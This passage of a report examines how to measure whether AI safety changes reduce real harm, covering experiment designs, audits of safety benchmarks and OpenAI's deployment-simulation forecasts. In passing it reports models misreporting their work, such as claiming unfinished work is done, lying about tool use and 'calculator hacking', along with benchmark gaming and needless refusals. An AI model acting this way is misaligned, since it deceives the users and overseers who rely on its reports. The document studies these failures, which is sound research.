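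Prasad's argument implies that an AI developer should not claim that a model causes less harm until a study has measured total harm. The opposing argument implies that the developer should measure the targeted harm, where the effect is large enough to detect, and check separately for other harms. The strength of Prasad's argument depends on what the developer changed. A filter that acts only in conversations about self-harm resembles a screening test, since it has few ways to affect anyone else. Prasad's argument is stronger for a newly trained model, which may answer every question differently, so there is less reason to assume that other harms stay the same.

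A developer can assign millions of users to one model or the other at little cost, whereas a screening trial has to recruit people and follow them for years. But harm from a chatbot is harder to count than deaths, because there is no equivalent of a death register for people harmed by a chatbot.

### Inconclusive totals and margins for other harms

There may be a real benefit even when a study finds no clear change in total harm. If the study in the running example has 10 million conversations per arm and the counts come out exactly as expected, the total falls from 1,000 events to 950. The 95% confidence interval runs from 137 fewer events to 37 more, so the change is not statistically significant. In the targeted category, events fall from 100 to 50, with an interval from 26 to 74 fewer. The developer has good evidence that it prevented about 50 events in that category, but can't tell whether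 harm elsewhere rose enough to cancel the benefit.

The Minnesota trial had a similar problem. With about 15,500 people in each group, the interval around its two extra deaths runs from roughly 100 fewer to 100 more per 10,000 people. That range includes the 64 fewer deaths that would have followed if screening had prevented the colon cancer deaths and caused no others.

A developer can decide before the study how much extra harm in other categories would be acceptable, then test whether the data exclude a larger increase. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and the limit is called the margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses such tests for what it calls guardrail metrics. For example, an experiment meant to increase music listening might also have to show that podcast listening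 has not dropped by more than the margin. Spotify recommends a release only if every guardrail metric passes.

In the running example, a natural margin is the benefit itself, half an event per 100,000 conversations. If the other categories, which together account for nine events per 100,000, rise by less than that, total harm has still fallen. Assuming their true rate doesn't change, ruling out a larger rise takes 7.85 × 0.00018 / 0.000005², or about 56 million conversations per arm, almost as many as the 61 million needed to detect the fall in the total. Measuring other harms separately therefore does not avoid dilution if the developer wants to show that total harm fell. A margin of 10% needs only 17 million conversations per arm, but it would allow a rise of 0.9 events per 100,000, almost twice the benefit.

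Setting a separate margin for each category also requires a larger study. Schultzberg and colleagues show that when every guardrail has to pass, the company can test each one at the usual significance level but needs more power for each test. If nine independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them only 13% of the time (0.8⁹). For it to pass all nine about 80% of the time, each guardrail needs about 98% power. With one event per 100,000 conversations in each category and a margin of 50%, this takes about 13 million conversations per arm. Even then, several categories could each rise by less than 50%, and together these rises could far outweigh the benefit.

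A developer testing a filter can use a smaller sample by comparing only the conversations in which the filter would act. To identify these in both arms, the developer also runs the filter silently for users who don't have it, marking conversations without changing them. If the marked conversations contain the whole targeted category and 0.2 other events per 100,000 of all conversations, the number of conversations needed to detect the fall drops from 61 million to about 6 million. The comparison has to include what users do afterwards, since someone whose request the filter blocks may get worse advice elsewhere.

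The margin is a value judgement, and setting it in advance stops the developer from choosing one to fit the results. A developer might accept 10% more needless refusals but no measurable increase in suicides. The developer should also say what it will do if the study can't exclude a rise above the margin, since the harm may be absent or the study may be too small.

### Releasing a model in random stages

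Developers often release a new model gradually. If they choose the early users at random, the release becomes an experiment with little extra effort. The old and new models are then in use at the same time, so the same news, seasons and fashions affect the use of both. The alternative is to compare harm before and after the release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) recommends repeating the same measurements on live traffic once a model is out, but what people ask may have changed in the meantime.

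The main threat is clustering: if each user always gets the same model, conversations by the same person are not independent, and one vulnerable person may have several harmful ones. The previous section's correction for related prompts, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, applies here, with *m* as the number of conversations per user. For rare events, ρ is roughly the chance that another of a user's conversations is harmful, given that one was. With 50 conversations per user and a ρ of 0.01, the study needs about 1.5 times as many conversations, or 91 million per arm from 1.8 million users.

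Spillover between the two groups is also a problem because it usually makes them look more alike than they should. For example, someone using the new model may pass its advice to a friend who has the old one, or a user of the old model may harass someone in the other group. Wilson and Uminsky (2017), in *The Power of A/B Testing under Interference*, prove that such contact changes a test's power, so a calculation that ignores it may give the wrong sample size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends assigning whole groups, such as school classes or teams, when their members influence one another. That reduces spillover but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

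Gradual release can also help to detect spillover. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) proposes a test that uses data from successive stages and does not require knowing how users affect one another. If users don't affect one another, the new model's estimated effect should be about the same whether 5% or 50% of them have it.

The guidelines for AI trials also set a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. At that level the running example would need about 104 million conversations per arm instead of 61 million.

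Releasing a new model to a few users first limits the damage if it turns out to be worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited releases with monitoring and preset stopping rules where full trials aren't feasible. A limited release can catch a large increase in a common harm, but an arm of 100,000 conversations would contain only about ten harmful events in this example.

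### Keeping some users on the old model

A developer can keep a random holdout group on the old model for months after most users have the new one. The group on the new model is so large that it adds almost no chance variation, so the holdout group needs only about 31 million conversations to detect the 5% fall in total harm.

A longer study can find effects that a short one misses. Sigerson and colleagues report that a typical experiment on an online platform lasts between three days and three months, although at least seven platforms have run some longer experiments on single features. In one of their examples, YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout group. In an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those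 at two months. Dependence on a chatbot might also develop too slowly for a two-week test to detect.

The main objection to a holdout group is ethical. If the new model is safer, a holdout group with 31 million conversations suffers about 157 harmful events that the new model would have prevented. This may be acceptable for mild harms, or when nobody knows which model is safer, but it is hard to defend for suicides when the developer already has good evidence of a benefit. Releasing the new model more slowly, to users in random order, avoids part of the problem because the comparison group is people still waiting for the new model, and the developer can stop the comparison once the answer is clear.

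Holdout groups become less useful over time. People in the group may use the new model through another account or at work, which makes the two groups more alike. The developer also has to keep both models unchanged, or users' results will reflect a mixture of versions.

### Switching everyone back and forth

In a switchback experiment, the developer switches the whole service, or all of it in one region, between the two versions. Everyone has the same version at any moment, so users can't spread the effect of one version to people who have the other. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) finds that this design is robust to spillover between users but vulnerable to effects that carry over from one period to the next. For example, a person may get bad advice on Monday and act on it on Thursday, when the other version is running.

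Hu and Wager calculate that halving the error in such an experiment takes four times as long without carryover, but eight times as long with carryover under a standard design. A developer can avoid most of this extra time by ignoring the data from just after each switch, if the effects fade quickly. This would help measure spam or attempted hacking, which a developer may see within hours, but not an injury that happens weeks after a conversation.

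The precision of a switchback experiment depends on the number of switches between versions, as *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains, so even billions of conversations can't make up for too few switches. If the harm rate varies by 10% from day to day for reasons unrelated to the model, detecting a 5% fall takes 7.85 × 2 × 0.10² / 0.05², or 63 days on each version. The service, its users and its safeguards may all change over those four months. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises against the design when systems change rapidly or carryover is strong, and both are likely for many of the harms a chatbot can cause.

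### Sampling risky conversations more often

All these designs need to find harmful events, but nobody can read 61 million conversations. Platforms with a similar problem use stratified sampling. An automated classifier sorts content by risk, reviewers check a larger share of the riskier content, and analysts then weight the results to represent all content. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people label a sample from every risk level.

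In the running example, suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky, and these contain 90% of the harmful events. If reviewers divide their labeling optimally between risky and other conversations, they need to label about 10 million conversations per arm instead of 61 million. More than three quarters of the labels go to conversations not marked as risky, because the few harmful events among them count heavily in the total. If the risky 1% contained 99% of the harmful events, 2.4 million labels per arm would be enough. Sampling this way reduces only the number of labels, and the conversations must still take place.

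*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It selects images and videos by view count and risk score, and a language model labels them. This is about 15 times as fast as human review and costs less than a tenth as much. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with other platforms' rates.

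As with the LLM judge in the previous section, false alarms can outnumber real events when violations are rare, so Dobi and colleagues write their prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. Developers can subtract the expected number of false alarms, but chance variation in that number remains. If the labelling model wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations in the running example, detecting the fall in total harm would take about 690 million conversations per arm. If this error rate were 0.1000% on the old model's conversations and 0.0995% on the new one's, that difference alone would look the same as the entire safety gain.

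Even with perfect labels, a reviewer usually can't see whether the person followed the model's advice.

### Linking users to outside records

To learn what happened afterwards, researchers could ask users for permission to link their accounts to hospital or death records. *Early detection of clinically significant prostate cancer*, the protocol of the Finnish screening trial ProScreen, shows how to plan the size of such a study. The ProScreen researchers used 30 years of national death statistics to predict how many men would die of prostate cancer. They calculated that they needed 506 such deaths to have 80% power to detect a one-quarter reduction in the death rate from screening. The trial's power depends mainly on the number of these deaths, however many men enrol.

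Outside records make dilution worse because they include harm unrelated to the chatbot. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 users go to hospital for self-harm each year, and the old model contributes to 2% of these admissions. A new model that halves that share would lower admissions from 100 to 99 per 100,000. Detecting this would take about 156 million people per arm, each followed for a year.

As in lung cancer screening, concentrating on people at high risk greatly reduces the number of participants needed. Suppose 1,000 in 100,000 users who have mentioned self-harm to the chatbot go to hospital each year, and the old model contributes to 10% of the admissions. If a new model halves that contribution, the rate falls to 950 in 100,000, and about 610,000 people per arm would be enough to detect the change. Researchers should identify these users before assigning them a model, since the model may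 affect whether people mention self-harm.

These numbers are also invented, and such a study would face serious obstacles. Many people who talk to a chatbot about self-harm would not want those conversations linked to their medical records, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Hospital records leave out people who are hurt but never seek treatment, and a user's own records would not show harm to other people.

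## What audits of the benchmarks have found

Studies of total harm have to be very large, so developers mostly support their safety claims with benchmark scores. Researchers have therefore audited the benchmarks to check which dangers they cover, whether tests of the same danger give similar results, and whether a score reflects one kind of behaviour or several. These audits can uncover reasons why a better score might not mean safer behaviour, but they don't measure harm, so they can't show how much of it a given gain prevents.

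### What 210 benchmarks test

Yu and colleagues conducted the broadest audit. They searched conference papers and preprints for those that introduce a safety benchmark, then coded the benchmarks in batches. New patterns stopped appearing after about 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only known dangers with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new triggers for dangers that researchers already expect, for example by having software rewrite prompts until one works. Five test well-understood problems from other parts of machine learning, such as errors on unfamiliar data, and two search for dangers that nobody has anticipated. This narrow coverage is a serious gap only if the untested dangers cause much of the harm, and the review has no data on that.

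The scoring is also coarse. Most benchmarks (166, or 79%) use a pass or failure rate as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or industry standards. Finer scales may not track harm either, since nobody has shown that halving a model's toxicity score halves the harm from toxic replies. Most benchmarks (143, or 68%) also test single replies in isolation, although some harms may develop only over a long conversation.

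Yu and colleagues describe their counts as trends rather than exact measurements. They sampled only published benchmarks, including some for systems quite unlike chatbots, such as self-driving cars. Developers' unpublished tests may be better or worse.

### Weighting failures by how often people make each request

Live use gives more weight to common requests, while a benchmark gives each category whatever weight its designers chose. Yu and colleagues show how much this can matter by combining refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, with exposure figures from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot queries that they also used for their copyright estimate. For each category they calculate

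$$\text{weighted failure rate} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of live queries in the category}$$

The result estimates the share of all queries in which a model would comply with a request of that kind. The table below applies the formula to two of the older models in their data, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's small Llama 3 8B.

| Category | Share of WildChat queries | Opus refuses | Llama refuses | Opus: not refused per 10,000 queries | Llama: not refused per 10,000 queries |
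|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 90.0% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 91.0% | 82.2% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 185 | 117 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 79.3% | 14 | 16 |
| All four | 6.91% | 85.1% (average) | 82.9% (average) | 200 | 137 |

Opus has a better average refusal rate than Llama but would let through almost 50% more requests, because it refuses fewer requests for sexual content, by far the most common category. Adding up the weighted categories therefore reverses the order of these two models, although Yu and colleagues write that their weighting preserves the ranking of models. It does so only within each category. A shorter table in the paper swaps the figures for violence and sexual content, but the full table in the appendix follows the formula.

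Weighting by exposure alone almost removes self-harm from the total. If a model failed equally often in both categories, a self-harm failure would have to be about 120 times as harmful as a sexual-content failure for the two categories to cause equal harm. Someone might well judge self-harm failures to be that much worse, in which case Opus could again be the safer model. The exposure figures are also rough, because WildChat's users are not a representative sample and some of its sexual content may be harmless. The formula also assumes that a model refuses live requests as often as test requests.

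Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, on the mental health of American teenagers, takes the number of users into account. In scenarios about suicide attempts that result in injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But many more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude, so Yu and colleagues estimate about 46,200 such conversations a month for the OpenAI model and 2,300 for Anthropic's. After weighting by severity and by how far the replies fell short, they estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5 in total, but roughly 30% lower per conversation. These estimates depend on an assumed number of conversations per teenager, and Yu and colleagues stress that they are not counts of real injuries.

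### Safety scores that rise with general ability

An older line of criticism holds that many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on the chat models of the time. They use the title word to mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense:

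$$C_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

Here *z* is model *i*'s result on test *j*, in standard deviations above or below the average model. The weights *w*, found by principal component analysis, are those that spread the models' scores out as much as possible. The resulting capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety score. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

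Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies to 80 questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Researchers used both benchmarks to measure alignment with human preferences, and people prefer competent answers, so strong correlations are not surprising. Neither benchmark targets a particular danger such as self-harm or jailbreaks.

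If scores on a safety benchmark correlate strongly with general capability, a developer could probably raise its score just by training a larger model. The gain would then be poor evidence that the developer's safety work had succeeded, but the larger model could still cause less harm. For example, a model that knows more about drug interactions will probably recommend fewer dangerous doses, whether the developer calls the improvement safety or capability.

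Greater ability can also make the remaining failures worse. Suppose a new model helps with half as many hacking requests, but its help is three times as likely to produce a working attack. Harm from hacking then rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), even though the failure rate has halved. Ren and colleagues argue more generally that more capable systems should cause fewer accidents but can do more damage when people misuse them.

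A test can correlate weakly with capability and still be bad, since random scores would also correlate weakly with it. A strong correlation across 26 models from many developers doesn't show where the gain in a particular release came from. Schultzberg's warning about comparing whole models of very different ability also applies here.

### Whether tests of the same danger agree

If two benchmarks both measure refusal, they should rank models in roughly the same order, and their rankings should agree less with those from benchmarks that measure something else. Psychologists have checked their tests this way since the 1950s. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this check to 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark, and grouped the benchmarks by what their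 designers said they measured. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four whose results depended too much on how the models formatted their answers, which left 48.

Capability tests with the same label consistently ranked the models similarly, but safety tests with the same label often did not. Within the categories of refusal, bias, and detecting unsafe content, many of the correlations between tests were close to zero or negative. A model could therefore rank well on one refusal test and badly on another, so whether it looks safe would depend on which test the developer chose.

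Desai and colleagues also compared results item by item. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which items a model would pass, using either one underlying ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by how often they ranked a random pass above a random failure. Using separate abilities raised that rate by 1.2 percentage points for capability tests that share a label and by 3.2 points for safety tests that do. Safety tests that share a label therefore have less in common than capability tests that do, though the difference is modest.

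Some safety tests seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. One item in BBQ, a social bias test, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. A model may wrongly answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, with a difference in correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

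In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, race and education. The test penalises differences between groups, so a model that knows more about real income inequality may do worse. Model rankings on the test correlated more strongly with tests of knowledge than with other tests of bias. An improvement could come from fairer treatment or from less accurate predictions.

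Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject. When they classified formats only by whether an LLM judge did the scoring, a shared subject no longer helped to predict agreement. One multiple-choice test of refusal produced model rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of tests in which models write a reply, which suggests that picking the safe option from a list is a different skill from refusing a request.

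Bias takes many forms, and a model may improve on one while getting worse on another. Two accurate tests should then disagree, so weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they did not control for general ability in their comparisons. They used only single-turn tests, nearly all of which they could score automatically in English. Their results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so the pattern is not limited to one generation. But like Ren and colleagues, they compared different models rather than tracking how a model's scores change when its developer modifies it.

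### What a HarmBench score combines

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examines whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. The audit uses 81 models and 398 items from HELM Safety. Two LLM judges had scored each reply, and the auditors counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it full marks. By that standard, 67% of replies passed.

The items are of three kinds. There are 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If a single tendency explains the results, the chance that model *i* passes item *j* should follow a formula such as

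$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, *b* is the difficulty of the item and *a* is how sharply the item separates models. With *a* = 2, a model whose θ equals the item's difficulty passes half the time, and one whose θ is a point higher passes 88% of the time. The auditors compared versions of this formula with a version that gives each model three tendencies, one for each kind of item. They fitted each version to 80% of the results and used it to predict the rest, repeating this with five random splits.

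The version with three tendencies predicted the hidden results better than the single-tendency versions every time. Its average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, was 0.258. The error was 0.322 for the best single-tendency version, which also allows for weak models passing some items by luck. This means the typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 72% to 77%. Splitting the items into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and misinformation, gave almost the same error (0.255) but required a more complicated statistical model.

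A model's tendencies on direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785, but its tendency on copyright items correlated with these at only 0.45 and 0.60. The auditors suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. If a new model passed 40 more copyright items because it had memorised fewer books, its HarmBench score would rise by ten percentage points even if it refused exactly the same dangerous requests as its predecessor, such as requests for help with a weapon.

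Even without the copyright items, assuming separate tendencies to refuse direct and embedded requests predicted the results better than assuming a single tendency in all five splits. The improvement was small, with the error falling from 0.293 to 0.278. The two tendencies are closely related, so a model that refuses more direct requests will usually refuse more embedded ones too.

Mixing different kinds of items also affects comparisons between developers. The auditors matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar overall refusal ability, and on 13 items one developer's models still passed significantly more often. When they matched models separately on each kind of item, only one item still showed a significant difference. Much of the apparent difference may therefore come from combining unlike items, though separate matching can also hide real differences between developers.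 The analysis depends on HELM's LLM judges and a strict pass mark, so HarmBench's original scoring method might give different results.

### How a score can improve without safer behaviour

When developers train models to refuse harmful requests, the training prompts may resemble the test prompts. The model can then learn to refuse certain wordings without refusing the same request in other words. This is a real risk, because rewording mattered a lot in Angell and colleagues' experiment. The prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench are so alike that training on some of them may also improve results on the others while doing little to make real conversations safer.

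Test items can also leak into the training data. Yu and colleagues found that 186 of their 210 benchmarks (89%) use fixed data, which makes leaks more likely. Suppose a model normally fails on 20% of harmful requests, but has learned the expected answers to 100 of a benchmark's 400 items. It passes those 100 and fails 60 of the other 300, so its measured failure rate is 15% instead of 20%. Developers can check for this by writing new items of the same kind and comparing the two failure rates, but the comparison won't reveal the problem if the model recognises both sets as tests.

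Yu and colleagues recommend such checks but document no case in which leaked items raised a safety score. A model probably learns little from a leaked request unless the expected refusal leaks with it. Multiple-choice tests are more vulnerable to leaks because the model only has to memorise the letter of each correct answer.

There is better evidence that models gain points by refusing too much. A model that reacts to alarming words will refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse relationship between models' scores on harmful requests and their scores on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Estimating a separate ability for each of these two subjects improved predictions of the results by 6.2 percentage points, more than for any other pair of subjects, compared with 2.1 points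 among the refusal tests themselves. A developer who reports only scores on harmful requests hides the harm from needless refusals.

Keywords can cause errors in scoring as well as in the model's replies. Some benchmarks count a reply as a refusal if it contains certain phrases. If "I'm sorry" is one of them, a model could pass by saying it and then giving the harmful instructions anyway.

Small changes to the test procedure can also change the scores of an unchanged model. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with HELM's on 14 shared benchmarks. HELM gives models a few worked examples before each question, while Desai and colleagues gave none. On the four benchmarks where the answer had to match a label exactly, the average rank correlation between the two rankings was only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on the other ten. These figures are rough because the comparison covered just three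 models. Still, a developer who changes the prompt format between releases could mistake the resulting change in scores for progress.

Developers also choose which results to publish. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on a model that is no safer than its predecessor, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show one. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many tests the developer ran.

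The choice of test items can favour a new model even when the developer publishes everything. OpenAI built one of its tests from real conversations that its earlier models had not handled well. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can make later models look better than they are. Suppose an old and a new model fail equally often in live use, but only half of their failures are on the same requests. On a test built from the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one half the time, so the failure rate appears to have halved. Taking equal numbers of requests from each model's failures would remove this advantage.

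## Forecasts checked against real traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, compares changes in the results of one of the company's own safety tests, the difficult prompts from real conversations described earlier, with changes in production traffic. The comparison is meant to promote another method, deployment simulation, but it also provides rare evidence on whether a better test score comes with fewer failures in live use.

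### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The simulation has five steps.

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
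4. The developer fixes the instructions of an LLM judge for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge scores real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

If the judge flags 20 in every 100,000 simulated replies as harassment and 30 in every 100,000 real ones, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5. The researchers treat a 1.5-fold overestimate as an equal error.

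The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. The 20 tracked categories include 11 kinds of harmful or forbidden content, such as hate and unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

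The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that other companies build on the models, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It therefore offers little evidence about misuse such as breaking into computers with a coding agent.

OpenAI studied its own models and used another, GPT-5 Thinking, to judge both the simulated and the real replies. Errors that the judge makes equally often in both don't show up in the comparison.

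### Gains on the difficult prompts

The two methods can be compared in 27 cases, covering nine categories of forbidden content over three changes of model. In 13 of them, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of those 13 cases, and simulation did so in 12.

Thirteen cases are too few to support a strong conclusion. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 25% to 81% for 7 of 13 and from 64% to 99.8% for 12 of 13. The first interval is so wide that the difficult prompts could predict worse than chance, no better than chance or fairly well. Both intervals are also too narrow, because they assume 13 independent cases, while the data come from three releases and the same categories recur.

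Three of the difficult prompts' six misses are in the extremism category. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, while the production rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. The researchers count these ties as wrong, which is fair to anyone who has to rely on the test, but the ties show only that the test was too easy. Without them, the difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and simulation in 9 of 10, and the two cases where simulation did better are both about help with violent crime.

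A developer who reports a safety gain is claiming that a failure rate has fallen. On the difficult prompts, this happened ten times.

| Change of model and category | Failure rate on difficult prompts | Flagged replies per 100,000 in production |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2** | | |
| Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% (−87%) | 38.0 to 17.8 (−53%) |
| Non-violent crime | 16.3% to 7.7% (−53%) | 23.6 to 13.2 (−44%) |
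| Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% (−41%) | 53.0 to 88.7 (+67%) |
| Sexual content about minors | 8.7% to 0.9% (−90%) | 9.4 to 7.2 (−23%) |
| Violent crime | 4.1% to 2.1% (−49%) | 19.7 to 24.9 (+26%) |
| Harassment | 29.4% to 19.0% (−35%) | 70.4 to 56.0 (−20%) |
| Self-harm | 7.2% to 4.7% (−35%) | 5.5 to 5.0 (−9%) |
| Graphic violence | 14.5% to 9.1% (−37%) | 11.3 to 11.4 (+1%) |
| **GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4** | | |
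| Self-harm | 4.7% to 1.3% (−72%) | 5.0 to 3.7 (−26%) |
| Non-violent crime | 7.7% to 0.0% (−100%) | 13.2 to 11.4 (−14%) |

The production rate fell in seven of the ten cases, each time by a smaller proportion than the test rate. It rose in the other three, though once by a negligible amount. One likely reason for the difference is that newer models have an advantage on a test built from older models' failures. Selecting cases where the test result improved also includes some that improved by chance. The production rates are uncertain too, because at a rate of 5 per 100,000, only about ten flagged replies about self-harm appear in a sample of 200,000 conversations.

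The difficult prompts gave some information about production. Their failure rate rose in 14 cases, and the production rate rose in 9 of those. Over all 27 cases, the rank correlation between the change on the difficult prompts and the change in production is 0.35, calculated from the study's published rates. The correlation for simulation is 0.64. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval for the difficult prompts would run from about zero to 0.65. These correlations are the closest available figures to the trial-level association required in medicine, although the outcome here is the model's behaviour rather than a person's health.

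When GPT-5.2 was released, the failure rate on the difficult prompts fell in eight of the nine categories and stayed at zero in the ninth. But the combined production rate fell by only 3%, from 233 flagged replies per 100,000 to 225. The combined rate for the other eight categories fell by 24%, but an increase in sexual content offset most of that improvement. These totals give every flagged reply the same weight, so someone who considers sexual content between adults a minor harm would see a larger gain.

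Simulation also failed to predict the rise in sexual content. Both methods measure how a new model handles past requests, so neither would detect a change in what people ask for.

### Assuming that nothing changes

A much cheaper forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. OpenAI's researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 publicly, along with the hypotheses that simulation would beat both this assumption and an estimate based on the difficult prompts. For each category they calculated a loss,

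$$L = -\frac{K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

where *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of flagged replies among *N* real ones. The loss is higher the more surprising the real count is under the forecast. They then tested whether simulation had the lower average loss.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against the previous model's rates | Against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, after a first simulation | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
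| 20 April, after release, with an improved simulation | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The researchers made the April forecasts before looking at the live results. Afterwards they found two mistakes, both favouring simulation. They had copied the old model's rate for invented facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 268, and had made a programming error in the estimates from the difficult prompts. Because they corrected these mistakes after seeing the results, they don't treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation. The forecasts they made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

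Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, and the overall result depended mostly on three of them. It was very accurate at forecasting lies about tools, predicting 198 flagged replies per 100,000 when the real figure was 207, up from 65 with the previous model. It was poor at forecasting invented facts, predicting 127 when the real figure was 322.

The third was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it has searched for something. The simulation forecast was that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000. It instead rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

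The researchers think simulation is most useful where behaviour changes a lot. Where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 elsewhere. But dividing the categories this way favours simulation in the first group, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 there, and by less than that in the second group. A developer also can't know before the release which group a category will fall into.

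In the study, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and model. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published data for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the real rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the previous model's rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times larger. When the typical error is that large, a forecast that a rate will fall from 10 to 8 per 100,000 is weak evidence that it will fall at all.

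The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour had more success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before the release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they found no new misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations and concluded that no new type occurs more than about three times in 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes the audit always notices a new behaviour that appears at least ten times. OpenAI estimates that the method cannot detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

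### Where the forecasts go wrong

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the live product or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own time in use. Let *r*(5.4) be its real failure rate, and let *r*(5.4 → 5.2) be its rate when it replays conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. Then

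$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}$$

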